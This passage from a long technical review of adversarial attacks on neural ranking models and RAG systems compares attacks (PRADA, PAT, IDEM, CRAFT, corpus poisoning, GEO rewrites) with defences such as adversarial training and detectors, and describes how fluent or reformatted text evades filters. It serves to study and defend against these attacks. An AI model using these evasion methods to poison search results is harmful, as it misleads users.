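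Language models shorten the list further, because an attacker who wants to insert a sentence doesn't have to search every possible string of words, nearly all of which are gibberish. IDEM, for example, chooses among at most 500 candidate sentences per document. Bigdeli and colleagues point out that most attacks before CRAFT still needed a surrogate model or repeated queries to the target. CRAFT does its searching during training and afterwards writes a sentence without either.

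Testing sample sentences doesn't give the defender a bound on what an attack can achieve. The attacker needs only one sentence to work, and after 500 failures the defender still knows little about the next sentence, or about what a different language model would write. A failed attack on an image model is stronger evidence of robustness, because the clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found suggest that further attempts would reach similar losses. For text, certificates based on randomly masking words cover every edit up to a set number of changed words, but a whole inserted sentence easily exceeds that number.

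### One word can be enough

In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how small an edit can be and still work. They chose one word that captured the query's general meaning and either added it to a document or substituted it for a similar word already there. Two versions of the attack used simple rules and needed no access to the ranking model. A third, with white-box access, used gradients to find up to 20 promising positions and kept the one that raised the score most.

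They ran the attacks on 97 TREC queries, each with a list of 100 candidate passages from MS MARCO. The targets were two common neural ranking models, one based on BERT and the other, monoT5, based on the language model T5. The table shows the share of passages that rose in the ranking at all on the 2019 queries. PRADA also had white-box access here, so it didn't need a surrogate model.

| Attack | BERT-based model | monoT5 |
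|---|---|---|
| One word at the start | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| One word replacing a similar one | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| One word, position chosen with gradients | 91.0% | 65.2% |
| PRADA | 96.7% | 69.8% |

On the BERT-based model, the best one-word attack came close to PRADA's success rate while changing about 1.5% of the text, compared with 12.3% for PRADA. It moved passages up by 13 places on average, compared with 18 for PRADA. On monoT5, the two attacks gained about the same number of places. All the success rates above 60% required white-box access. An attacker without it, using the simple rules, could expect a success rate between 31% and 57%, counting the 2020 queries as well.

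This attacker has only 59 places to insert the chosen word in a 58-word passage. The defender doesn't know the word, so has to score about 1.8 million versions to check 30,000 words in all 59 places. The imaginary model from earlier would take three minutes per passage and two days for a list of 1,000. Checking for three words would take far longer, but even this is too slow for a search engine, which has to answer in a fraction of a second.

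The attack worked best on passages ranked roughly 40th to 80th. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that passages near the top already score about as high as they can, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. Scores may also be closer together in the middle of the list, so a small gain is enough to move a passage up.

A climb from 60th to 47th place matters little in an ordinary web search. It matters more in a system with several ranking stages. If only the top 50 passages go on to the next stage, a passage in 47th place is included, and the next model could rank it higher.

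## Why does training on adversarial documents protect only in part?

Adversarial training protects well against some of the attacks it includes and less well against similar ones. But ranking models trained to resist swapped words remain about as easy to fool with inserted text, and training on inserted text does little against swapped words. Attackers can write far more than any training set can include, so defenders have to guess which attacks to prepare for.

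### The worst case and its substitutes

A ranking model usually learns from examples that each contain a query q, a relevant document d⁺ and an irrelevant document d⁻. A common loss is

L = log(1 + e^(f(q, d⁻) − f(q, d⁺)))

where f is the relevance score. If the relevant document scores 2.0 and the irrelevant one 1.0, the loss is 0.31. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss, which pushes the two scores further apart.

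Adversarial training uses the same kind of objective that Mądry and colleagues wrote down for images. In ranking it becomes

min_θ E[ max_{d′ ∈ S(d⁻)} L(θ; q, d⁺, d′) ]

Here S(d⁻) is the set of versions of d⁻ that an attacker could produce, including the unedited one. Suppose the highest-scoring version scores 2.5. The training step then reduces a loss of 0.97 instead of 0.31, and the model learns to score both the manipulated version and the original below the relevant document.

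The worst version of a document is hard to find. A 58-word passage has about 31 million versions with three words swapped for synonyms, and the trainer would have to repeat the search for every example, and again whenever the model changes. In practice, people either shift the word vectors, where they can use gradients, or train on documents that a known attack has already produced.

### Shifting the word vectors

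The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the approach that needs the least compute. It shifts each word's vector e by a single gradient step of size ε, just as image attackers shift pixels. The trainer then runs the shifted version through the model and updates the parameters to reduce the loss on it, usually together with the loss on the original. PGD takes several smaller steps, which gets closer to the worst shift but needs more compute.

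*Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018), an early attempt to apply these ideas to search, explains why such small shifts can matter. Much of a neural network is close to linear, so a shift η changes a score w · e by w · η. Suppose a vector has 768 numbers and every weight in w is either 0.05 or −0.05. Moving each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 768 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.384. If the directions are random, the score typically changes by only about 0.014, because the effects mostly cancel out. FGSM chooses each direction by sign, so it finds weaknesses that random noise would almost never reveal.

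Researchers first used FGSM on modern retrievers mainly to improve ordinary search results, and it did, including on queries with typos. The most thorough test of its value as a defence came much later, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). They trained dense retrievers and neural ranking models with a version of PGD that starts from a random shift and takes a single gradient step, which makes it closer to FGSM than to the many-step PGD used on images.

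This kind of training has two major weaknesses. The first is that a small shift in a word's vector rarely lands on another real word. The model may become less sensitive to replacement words whose vectors are nearby, which would help against synonyms, but most replacements are much further away.

The shift also leaves the number of vectors unchanged, so a 58-word passage still has 58 vectors. An inserted sentence adds perhaps fifteen vectors and moves those after it to later positions. Raising ε allows larger shifts but not insertions, so stronger training doesn't bring inserted text into S.

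### Training on finished documents

The alternative is to edit real text. Tamber and colleagues did this with a penalty that applies whenever an edit raises a document's score:

L_total = L + w · max(0, f(q, d′) − f(q, d))²

If an edit raises a score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. The weight w sets how much robustness counts in training relative to ordinary ranking.

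They used this penalty for random changes to characters and words, for word swaps chosen with gradients (a method called HotFlip), and for unrelated sentences inserted into a passage. None of these changes should make a document more relevant, so any rise in score is a mistake. Pasting the query into a passage is less clear-cut, so they penalised the model only if an irrelevant passage containing the query outscored the relevant one.

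The edited documents are at least things an attacker could publish, but they are a tiny sample. If A is the set of documents the trainer has generated, then

max_{d′ ∈ A} L ≤ max_{d′ ∈ S} L

because A is only a part of S. The trainer is reducing a lower bound on the worst case. The loss on A can fall almost to zero while something outside A still works perfectly well. The sample also goes out of date, because documents that exploit the model's weaknesses at the start of training may miss those it has at the end.

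The gains can be modest even when training and testing use the same attack. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* used its own attack to generate 7,000 adversarial documents and trained a retriever to treat them as irrelevant. The share of attacks that put an adversarial document in first place fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a success rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. The experiment was preliminary and used one document per training example. Using more might work better.

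### What carries over to other attacks

Tamber and colleagues tested each kind of training against every kind of attack. Their neural ranking model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, reordered the top 100 passages for TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. For attacks that change words or characters, they edited irrelevant passages for up to 512 steps, stopping when a passage ranked first.

Nearly all these attacks eventually succeed, so the table's first three columns give the average number of editing steps needed, with failures counted as 512. Higher is better for the defender. "Fluent swaps" are replacements that a language model suggests because they fit the sentence. The next two columns give attack success rates, so lower is better. Adding an unrelated sentence succeeds if it raises the score of a highly relevant passage at all, and pasting in the query succeeds if it moves an irrelevant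 passage to first place. The last column gives clean effectiveness as NDCG@10, averaged over twelve test sets. NDCG@10 gives credit for every relevant document in the top ten, with more credit for more relevant documents and higher ranks.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Fluent swaps | Unrelated sentence | Pasted query | Clean NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
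| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| PGD on word vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| All four combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Training on inserted text almost eliminated the insertion attacks but made the model slightly easier to fool with swaps. Training on random edits or HotFlip swaps made every attack that changes words or characters harder, but left insertions about as effective as before.

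Some protection carries over, but mostly between attacks that change a text in similar ways. Training on random edits needs no gradients, yet it raised the number of HotFlip swaps an attacker needed from 62 to 106, a bigger improvement than PGD achieved.

PGD helped against random edits but added only about three steps against fluent swaps. At the highest strength that Tamber and colleagues tried, the success rate of pasted queries rose from 3.08% to 4.86%. These weak results matter because trainers can apply PGD without choosing an attack, which might suggest that it protects against more of them.

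The dense retriever was harder to protect. Combined training raised the average number of swaps HotFlip needed from 16 to 24, but the attack still succeeded every time. The success rate of unrelated sentences fell from 31.2% to 10.4%.

For this retriever, stronger PGD training went along with better resistance to unrelated sentences, with a rank correlation of −0.58 between training strength and attack success. This correlation measures how consistently attack success falls as training gets stronger, not how far it falls. Even the strongest PGD training only lowered the success rate to 27.0%.

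Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can improve them. Training these models on inserted text did help against swaps, raising the average number of HotFlip steps from 94 to 142. Nobody has a good explanation for why it helps reward models and not ranking models, so a search company would have to test whether it helps its own model.

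They also tried to teach models to judge passages by meaning instead of wording, by training them to give a passage and its paraphrase the same score. This hardly helped the ranking model, which became slightly easier to fool with random edits and HotFlip swaps. Paraphrases that aren't written to fool a model apparently contain few of the changes an attacker would look for.

### How hard the attacker tries

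The effort behind an attack can change how good a defence looks. Tamber and colleagues attacked an ordinary retriever and one with strong training on random edits, using a small search and a large one. The small search tried up to 64 versions of a passage at each of 128 steps, and the large one up to 256 at each of 512 steps.

| Retriever | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
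| Strong training on random edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The defence seems to solve most of the problem when the search is small, but more than three-quarters of the attacks still succeed when the search is large, even though the training uses the same kind of edit as the attack.

The large search is an extreme case, since it can score 131,072 versions of a single passage. A stranger who sent that many queries to a search engine would probably attract attention, but someone who has downloaded the model can run the search privately. Even then, hundreds of random edits turn a passage into obvious gibberish, which a filter could remove. The training still helps, because it forces the attacker to do more work and damage the text more.

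### PRADA, PAT and semantic collisions

None of those tests used the published ranking attacks PRADA and PAT. In *RobustMask*, a paper about a certified defence, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks on two adversarially trained models for comparison. They trained one version of a BERT ranking model with PGD on its word vectors and another on documents altered by PAT, which adds a short trigger phrase.

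They also used semantic collisions, text designed to look relevant to a model although it has little to do with the query. The table gives attack success rates for the top ten on the 2019 TREC queries. The goal was apparently to lift a document from just outside the top ten into it, which is much easier than lifting it from rank 1,000.

| Model | Pasted query | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
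| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| BERT, PGD training | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| BERT, PAT training | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| BGE, no defence | 97.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35.7% |

Liu and colleagues call these figures the "defense success rate" in the table's caption but discuss them as attack success in the text. The text must be right, because otherwise the undefended BERT model would be stopping 92.9% of pasted queries and the paper's defence would be making things much worse.

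PGD training halved PRADA's success rate, which fits the idea that it helps most against synonyms. However, it raised the rate at which semantic collisions reached the top ten from 51.2% to 75.6%. Each percentage is based on only 41 or 42 attacked documents, so this is a rise from 21 successes to 31. The success rate for reaching the top 20 fell slightly, from 70.7% to 68.3%. PGD clearly did not protect against collisions, but it is much less certain that it makes them more effective.

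PAT training lowered PRADA's success rate more than PGD training did, and it cut the success rate of pasted queries from 92.9% to 57.1%. But it lowered PAT's own success rate only from 29.3% to 26.8%, a difference of one document. Although PAT's rate had less room to fall, this is still hard to reconcile with the idea that in adversarial training a model simply memorises the attack it was trained on.

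Some of the protection may come from the retrained model being different from the original, rather than more robust. BGE, an ordinary embedding model with no defence, had a PRADA success rate of 35.7%, slightly lower than the PGD-trained BERT's 38.1%. If the PRADA documents exploited quirks of the original BERT model, any retraining that changed those quirks would make the documents less effective. An attacker who targeted the retrained model could then do considerably better than 38.1%. Testing this would require rebuilding every attack against every defended model.

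### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Defenders often expect to pay for robustness with worse results on honest documents. To see why, take a relevant and an irrelevant document for the same query. The model can fail under attack because it already had the two in the wrong order, which is a natural error, or because it had them in the right order and some allowed edit reversed it, which is a boundary error. Nothing else can go wrong, so

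attacked error = natural error + boundary error

Suppose a model orders 8% of pairs wrongly, and an attacker could reverse another 15%. Its error under attack is 23%. After adversarial training, the two figures might be 9.5% and 6%, for a total of 15.5%. The model does much better under attack, but its users get slightly worse results when nobody attacks.

A trainer can target the two errors with a loss of the form

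L_clean + λ · D(f(q, d), f(q, d′))

The first term rewards correct ranking of clean documents. The second penalises D, the difference between the scores before and after an edit, and λ sets the balance. With a very large λ, the easiest solution is to give every document the same score, which edits can't change but which is useless for ranking. Smaller values of λ can still make it harder for the model to distinguish documents that differ in important ways. For example, two drug names may have similar vectors, but a medical search engine needs to tell them apart.

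Tamber and colleagues note that earlier work on robust ranking models concentrated on synonym swaps. A penalty on score changes trained this way covers only those swaps, however carefully the trainer balances the two terms of the training loss.

The formula does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because it splits the total into two parts without implying that reducing one must increase the other. An upper bound on the attacked error would not show this either, since it only limits how large that error can be. If no allowed edit can make an irrelevant document as useful as the relevant one, a perfect ranking model would have no errors of either kind.

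Robustness and accuracy inevitably conflict when S includes edits that really improve a document, like the shop's sentence about cooked rice. A model that doesn't raise the page's score after such an edit is robust by the formal definition, but its score for the page is wrong. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from defining S badly, and better training can't fix that.

Experimental results differ on how much adversarial training lowers ranking quality. Liu and colleagues found in *RobustMask* that PGD training lowered BERT's MRR@10 from 87.1 to 82.6 on the 2019 TREC queries, and its NDCG@10 from 71.0 to 66.8. Only 43 of those queries have relevance labels. MRR@10 would fall by that much if the first relevant document slipped from first to second place on about four of them. The drop in NDCG@10 makes chance a less convincing explanation, but a loss of this size on 43 queries is weak evidence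 that adversarial training generally lowers ranking quality.

For the ranking model that Tamber and colleagues trained with PGD, NDCG@10 on the same year's queries fell only from 78.6 to 78.4, and the average over twelve test sets rose from 61.5 to 62.2. They chose the shift size that gave the lowest loss on clean examples held back from training, which may explain much of the difference. PGD can help when the shifts are small, but when they are too large, the model has to learn from inputs that no longer resemble the text. The retriever's score on Natural Questions, for example, fell from 51.6 to 42.5 at the highest PGD strength, although its average over all the test sets was still slightly above that of the untrained version.

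How much adversarial training reduces a model's accuracy on ordinary documents depends heavily on the strength of the training. A moderate amount can improve robustness without reducing that accuracy, so the trade-off is milder than usually described. But a defender who wants much more robustness than a moderate setting provides may have to accept some loss of accuracy.

### When it is worth doing

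Adversarial training has a practical advantage over most other defences because all the extra work happens before anyone searches. The model stays the same size and answers queries as quickly as before. RobustMask, by comparison, scores many randomly masked copies of each document (50, 100 or 200 in tests).

A company that runs a search engine can afford this training. In the experiments by Tamber and colleagues, the version that needed the most computation combined all four methods. It took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the retriever, and about 40 hours on four of them for the ranking model. After this training, the ranking model was better at ordinary search, took more than twice as many random edits to fool, and almost stopped responding to unrelated sentences.

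Waiting for larger models is not a reliable alternative to adversarial training, because robustness does not always improve with size. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of one family of reward models, and the middle one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool. Unrelated sentences most often fooled the largest, with 8 billion. Among the Qwen3 retrievers, however, larger models mostly resisted corpus poisoning better.

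The combined training looks like the best choice for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, although it was slightly worse than specialised training against some attacks. HotFlip training alone, for example, forced the attacker to make 178 swaps on average, compared with 151 for the combination. But neither Tamber and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their trained models against IDEM or CRAFT, which insert a sentence written to suit both the query and the document. The sentences inserted in training were unrelated to the passage, and the pasted queries just repeated what the user typed. A model could learn to ignore both and still score a passage higher for a fluent sentence that appears to answer the question.

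A defender could add such sentences to the training set too. But that would take another round of training, and a dense retriever would also need new vectors for the whole collection, whereas the attacker only has to switch to a different language model.

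## Why do detectors miss attacks they were not trained on?

A search engine can put a detector in front of its ranking model instead of retraining the model. But most detectors look for traces of particular attacks, such as a strange synonym or a stray phrase at the start, and a new attack may leave different traces or hardly any. The only thing all these attacks have in common is that they make a document look more relevant, and a detector can't safely treat that as suspicious because good documents look relevant too.

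### Four kinds of detector

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of detector. Three need no examples of attacks to learn from. Each gives a passage a score, and the search engine removes passages on the wrong side of a threshold.

The keyword filter is the kind of spam filter that caught keyword stuffing but missed most of PRADA's synonym swaps.

The perplexity filter uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. For a passage of n words,

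perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 40 means the next word was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 40 equally likely words. The filter removes passages with high perplexity, on the theory that an attacker's edits make the text less natural.

The acceptability filter removes passages that look ungrammatical. It is a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained on a linguistics data set to tell well-formed sentences from badly formed ones.

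The fourth kind is a trained classifier. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to tell genuine passages from adversarial versions of them.

They built the examples from MS MARCO. For each query and each attack (PRADA, PAT or IDEM), they picked a passage that the ranking model had placed between 51st and 1,000th, edited it using that attack, and kept the result if it rose in the ranking. This produced about 164,000 adversarial passages, including 10,065 for testing.

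### A classifier that only recognises PRADA

The table shows the share of adversarial passages each detector caught and the share of genuine passages it wrongly flagged. Chen and colleagues tuned the thresholds of the first three detectors on all three attacks.

| Detector | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% | 28.5% |
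| Perplexity filter | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Acceptability filter | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 26.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on PRADA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| RoBERTa trained on all three | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% |

RoBERTa trained on PRADA classified 99.8% of passages correctly when the test also used PRADA. Its accuracy was about 50% on the other two attacks, PAT and IDEM. Labelling every passage genuine would have given the same accuracy, because half the passages in each test were genuine. RoBERTa caught 13 of the 3,338 PAT passages and none of the 3,472 IDEM passages.

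The classifier likely misses PAT passages because it was trained only on genuine passages and passages with PRADA's synonyms in them. The easiest way to separate those is to look for unnatural synonyms, and nothing in training rewarded the classifier for noticing an added phrase. PAT adds a phrase but keeps all the original words, so its passages look genuine to a classifier that checks for unnatural synonyms.

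Training a detector on one attack gave some protection against attacks that work in similar ways, as it does in adversarial training. IDEM and PAT both insert text, and a BERT classifier trained on IDEM caught 26.6% of PAT's passages but only 8.5% of PRADA's.

The acceptability filter was trained without any attack examples, yet it classified 73% of the whole test set correctly, compared with 66% to 68% for the RoBERTa classifiers trained on a single attack. It generalised better because PRADA and PAT tend to damage the grammar. But it also flagged about a quarter of genuine passages, and it was much worse at catching IDEM, which generates better sentences.

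Chen and colleagues raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 98.0% by training it on all three attacks, using more than 46,000 examples of each. A defender who has a large sample of an attack can therefore build a very accurate detector for it.

### What filtering does to the results

In search, good rankings matter more than accurate labels, so Chen and colleagues also tested the detectors on lists of 1,000 candidates from BM25, with up to three adversarial passages per query. Each detector removed the passages it flagged, and the ranking model sorted the rest. Every classifier in this test had been trained on all three attacks.

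| Filter | MRR@10 | Relevant passages removed per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.392 | – |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 | – |
| Keyword filter | 0.122 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.273 | 0.31 |
| Acceptability filter | 0.304 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.384 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.345 | 0.13 |

The first three filters did more damage than the attacks. MS MARCO usually labels only one passage per query as relevant, so a filter that removes 0.74 relevant passages per query loses the answer to most queries. These filters used thresholds that maximised accuracy on a half-adversarial set, which are far too aggressive when almost every passage in the list is genuine.

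When Chen and colleagues tuned the thresholds for MRR@10 instead, the three filters stopped doing harm because they removed almost nothing. The keyword filter caught no adversarial passages, the acceptability filter caught 0.1%, and the perplexity filter caught 1.2%.

Against attacks it had been trained on, RoBERTa recovered about three-quarters of the loss in MRR@10. Raising its threshold, so that it removed only passages with an adversarial score of at least 0.99 out of 1, brought MRR@10 to 0.385, and BERT reached 0.386 in the same way. But a classifier trained only on PRADA would have left almost all the PAT and IDEM passages in the list.

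### Why reading the query backfires

The classifier in the table's last row reads the query along with the passage. It labelled single passages more accurately (99.4% compared with 98.0%) and flagged half as many genuine passages. But filtering with it produced a worse ranking than using no filter.

Chen and colleagues explain that a classifier that sees the query partly becomes a relevance model. Their choice of passages makes this shortcut easy to learn. The original passages all ranked 51st or lower, so few were good answers, while every adversarial version had risen in the ranking. A classifier can do well on such data by flagging passages that match the query. In a real list, the passage that best matches the query is usually genuine, but this classifier is more likely to remove it.

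Detectors also caught more unfamiliar attacks when they could read the query. BERT trained on IDEM caught 46.1% of PAT's passages with the query, up from 26.6% without it, and RoBERTa's share rose from 11.7% to 37.4%. Different attacks make passages look relevant to the query, so a detector that relies on apparent relevance will generalise better, but it will also discard more of the passages that people are looking for.

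### Sixteen genuine passages for every three adversarial ones

RoBERTa's 98.0% accuracy sounds better than it is, because adversarial passages are rare in a real candidate list. Suppose a list of 1,000 contains three. The classifier trained on all three attacks labels 98.4% of genuine passages and 97.7% of adversarial ones correctly, so it removes

- 997 × 0.016 ≈ 16 genuine passages
- 3 × 0.977 ≈ 2.9 adversarial passages

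The share of removals that are mistakes is therefore

16 / (16 + 2.9) ≈ 0.85

or about five in six. To be right even half the time, the classifier would have to flag no more than 0.3% of genuine passages, less than a fifth of its actual rate. If adversarial passages were rarer still, the share of mistakes would be higher.

Most of the 16 genuine passages would be irrelevant to the query anyway, so MRR@10 recovers despite the many mistakes. The filter clearly improves results for people searching.

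False positives are much worse for the people who wrote the flagged passages. If the engine ran the classifier over all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and deleted whatever it flagged, a 1.6% error rate would remove about 141,000 genuine passages from the results for every query, including the queries they answer best. A search company can reduce the harm by ranking flagged pages lower or sending them to a person for review, although reviewers would then spend most of their time on genuine pages.

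### Fluent text leaves less to find

PRADA, PAT and IDEM date from 2022 and 2023, before attackers had today's language models. Bigdeli and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, used the usual measures to compare its text with text from older attacks. The best possible acceptability score is 1. The grammar error figures are averages from a smaller sample.

| Text | Perplexity | Acceptability | Grammar errors |
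|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 45.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| PAT | 54.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| IDEM | 43.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| AttChain | 46.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| CRAFT | 42.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

On average, CRAFT's documents are slightly more predictable than the originals and just as grammatical. They also got past an acceptability filter more often than documents from the other attacks in the comparison. A keyword filter flagged about as many of them as of the originals.

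Bigdeli and colleagues didn't try a classifier trained on CRAFT's own output, the kind of detector that worked best in 2023. They suggest that such a classifier could find subtler statistical patterns in the text. It might well catch CRAFT, but the 2023 results give little reason to expect it to catch the next attack too.

Perplexity filters have a more basic problem, because language models tend to write text that language models can predict. In the 2023 benchmark, the perplexity filter caught 27.6% of IDEM's passages and flagged 26.5% of genuine ones, barely better than picking at random. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), the paper that introduced AttChain, also found that the perplexities of original and adversarial documents overlapped, so any threshold would either flag too many original documents or miss too many adversarial ones.

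The filters still work on cruder attacks. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, perplexity easily separated HotFlip's jumbled passages from genuine ones.

Adversarial text is sometimes more fluent than genuine text. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a random adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), which introduces an attack on RAG systems, reports an AUC of 0.548 on Natural Questions and 0.760 on HotpotQA. On financial texts, the adversarial documents were more fluent than the real ones, so a filter for high perplexity missed all of them.

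*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites still lower figures for PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers written by a language model. The filter's AUC against it was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. Reversing the filter to remove unusually fluent passages would raise the MS MARCO figure to 0.88, but *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that on the financial texts this would penalise the most reliable genuine passages.

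*Attack-in-the-Chain* suggests detectors of machine-written text as a possible next step, but these would also penalise honest people who write with language models, such as a shop owner tidying up a product page or a clinic drafting its advice. As more ordinary pages come from language models, the fact that a machine wrote a page becomes weaker evidence that somebody wrote it to manipulate a ranking.

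Asking a language model to judge the text doesn't solve this either. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a test of whether GPT-4o could detect manipulation in documents that another language model had written to rank higher. Documents from the paper's own attack often evaded detection, while those from an older attack, Liar, did so much less often.

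### Looking at behaviour instead of wording

Xu and colleagues, who named the "signal mismatch" between fluent attacks and filters for abnormal text, recommend using other evidence. A defender could check where a document came from, how it behaves across many queries, or how much it changes the system's answer, none of which an attacker can alter just by writing better prose.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) uses the second kind of evidence. It looks for passages that appear in search results unusually often, regardless of their content, because passages made for corpus poisoning tend to do this. When adversarial items made up no more than 2% of a collection, the detector separated them perfectly from genuine ones (AUC 1.0) on all five collections tested. The average AUC fell to 0.92 at 10%, because that many adversarial items change what counts as unusual. However, an attacker who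 needs to add one document for every nine genuine ones should be easy to notice in other ways.

This is strong evidence against attacks that aim at many queries at once. It is less relevant to CRAFT or IDEM, which edit a document so that it ranks higher for one query. That document may not turn up for many other queries, so nothing would make it stand out.

Bigdeli and colleagues propose a check that might suit those attacks better. The search engine would reword the query, or rescore the results with a second, separately trained ranking model, and flag documents whose rank changed sharply. The check relies on CRAFT promoting documents much less on some models than on others. Nobody has yet reported how many legitimate pages it would flag.

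### Two detectors tested on unfamiliar attacks

Several recent papers test defences on attacks that were not used to build them. Two of the most informative study search systems in which a language model ranks pages or writes an answer from them. Website owners have responded to these systems by rewriting pages so that the systems favour them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

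Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *SCI-Defense* that many such rewrites use persuasion to influence the ranking model. For example, text added to the listing for a car hose told a story about testing rival hoses and concluded that this one was best, which moved the listing from tenth place to first. Their detector uses a language model to score each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads to a verdict. In practice, it flags a text when any score reaches 0.8. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

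Yu and colleagues set the thresholds using one family of attacks, then used the same thresholds for all the others. The first two rows of the table cover attacks from that family.

| Attack | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Added customer reviews | 96.2% |
| Added step-by-step reasoning | 89.6% |
| Appeals to authority | 100% |
| Fake social proof | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Exaggerated specifications | 30.8% |
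| Search-term stuffing | 25.0% |
| Added citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Lists of every possible use | 0.8% |

The detector flagged only 1.2% of honest texts. On the first two attacks, a perplexity filter with a similar false-alarm rate caught 3% to 5%. The detector can catch attacks it wasn't tuned on, as the results for authority and social proof show, but it explicitly checks for both devices. It misses attacks that use no persuasion, such as a listing that claims to suit every vehicle and every kind of mechanic.

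Many of the missed attacks were weak. The rewrites with added statistics reached the top three for 7.9% of queries, compared with 7.1% for untouched listings. Search-term stuffing did better, improving the target's rank for 36.7% of queries. The detector stopped only 3 of the 14 cases in which stuffing lifted a listing into the top three.

The detector also did worse on web pages than on products. It caught 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks on MS MARCO passages, compared with 97.5% and 100% on Amazon listings. An argument for an informative page sounds less like a sales pitch. The main figures may also overstate the detector's performance, since the same small model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the detector.

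The other defence demotes suspicious pages without labelling them. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model to place a page's GEO rewrite below both the original and other honest pages. A penalty kept the honest pages in roughly their usual order. They also gave written guidelines, drawn from the defence's successes and failures, to the language model that writes the answer. They call the combination GEO Defender.

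The defence was built from 36 examples of three rewriting methods and tested on 616 examples of seven methods, four of which were not used to build it. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. Averaged over five language models, the defence cut the success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%, while a perplexity filter left it at 50.0%. The protection largely held on the four new methods, though it varied more for two of them.

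This is the best evidence so far that a defence can learn something broader than the traces of one attack. But all seven methods rewrite pages for the same purpose, so they may have more in common than PRADA and IDEM do. They also predate the defence, so none was designed to evade it.

GEO Defender has a harder problem with honest rewrites. Li and colleagues note that the features GEO methods add, including statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, are also features of good pages, but they label every rewritten page in their training data as an attack. The defended systems kept using honest pages at 94% of the normal rate, but those pages hadn't been through a GEO tool. If a charity used one to make its health advice easier to find, the defence might demote that advice along with advertisers' pages.

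### Making attacks more expensive

A detector can be worth running even if it misses some attacks. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the main attacks had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest listings. Flagging long texts alone caught more than 80% of these attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%.

An attacker can easily get around a length limit, so Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks until they were no longer than an honest listing. The length check no longer caught them, but the share of targets in the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. Even a crude check can therefore help if attackers can evade it only by removing what made the attack work. But a length check would do little against CRAFT, which needs only one extra sentence.

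Several lightweight checks together could cover more attacks than any one of them. For example, the persuasion detector caught only 1.9% of rewrites that added keywords, but spam filters are good at catching heavy keyword stuffing. However, each extra check adds false alarms. If two checks each flag 1% of honest pages, and rarely the same ones, together they flag nearly 2%, or about 20 in every 1,000.

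Retraining also helps, and it may no longer take tens of thousands of examples, since GEO Defender used only 36. But the defender still has to find some examples of the new attack, which is difficult when the current detector misses them. An attacker who knows how the detector works may need to change very little. When Mohanty and colleagues changed only the formatting of their adversarial documents and kept the false claims, all 500 got past a filter that had worked against the original version.

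## What can be guaranteed about a ranking, and why is it so little?

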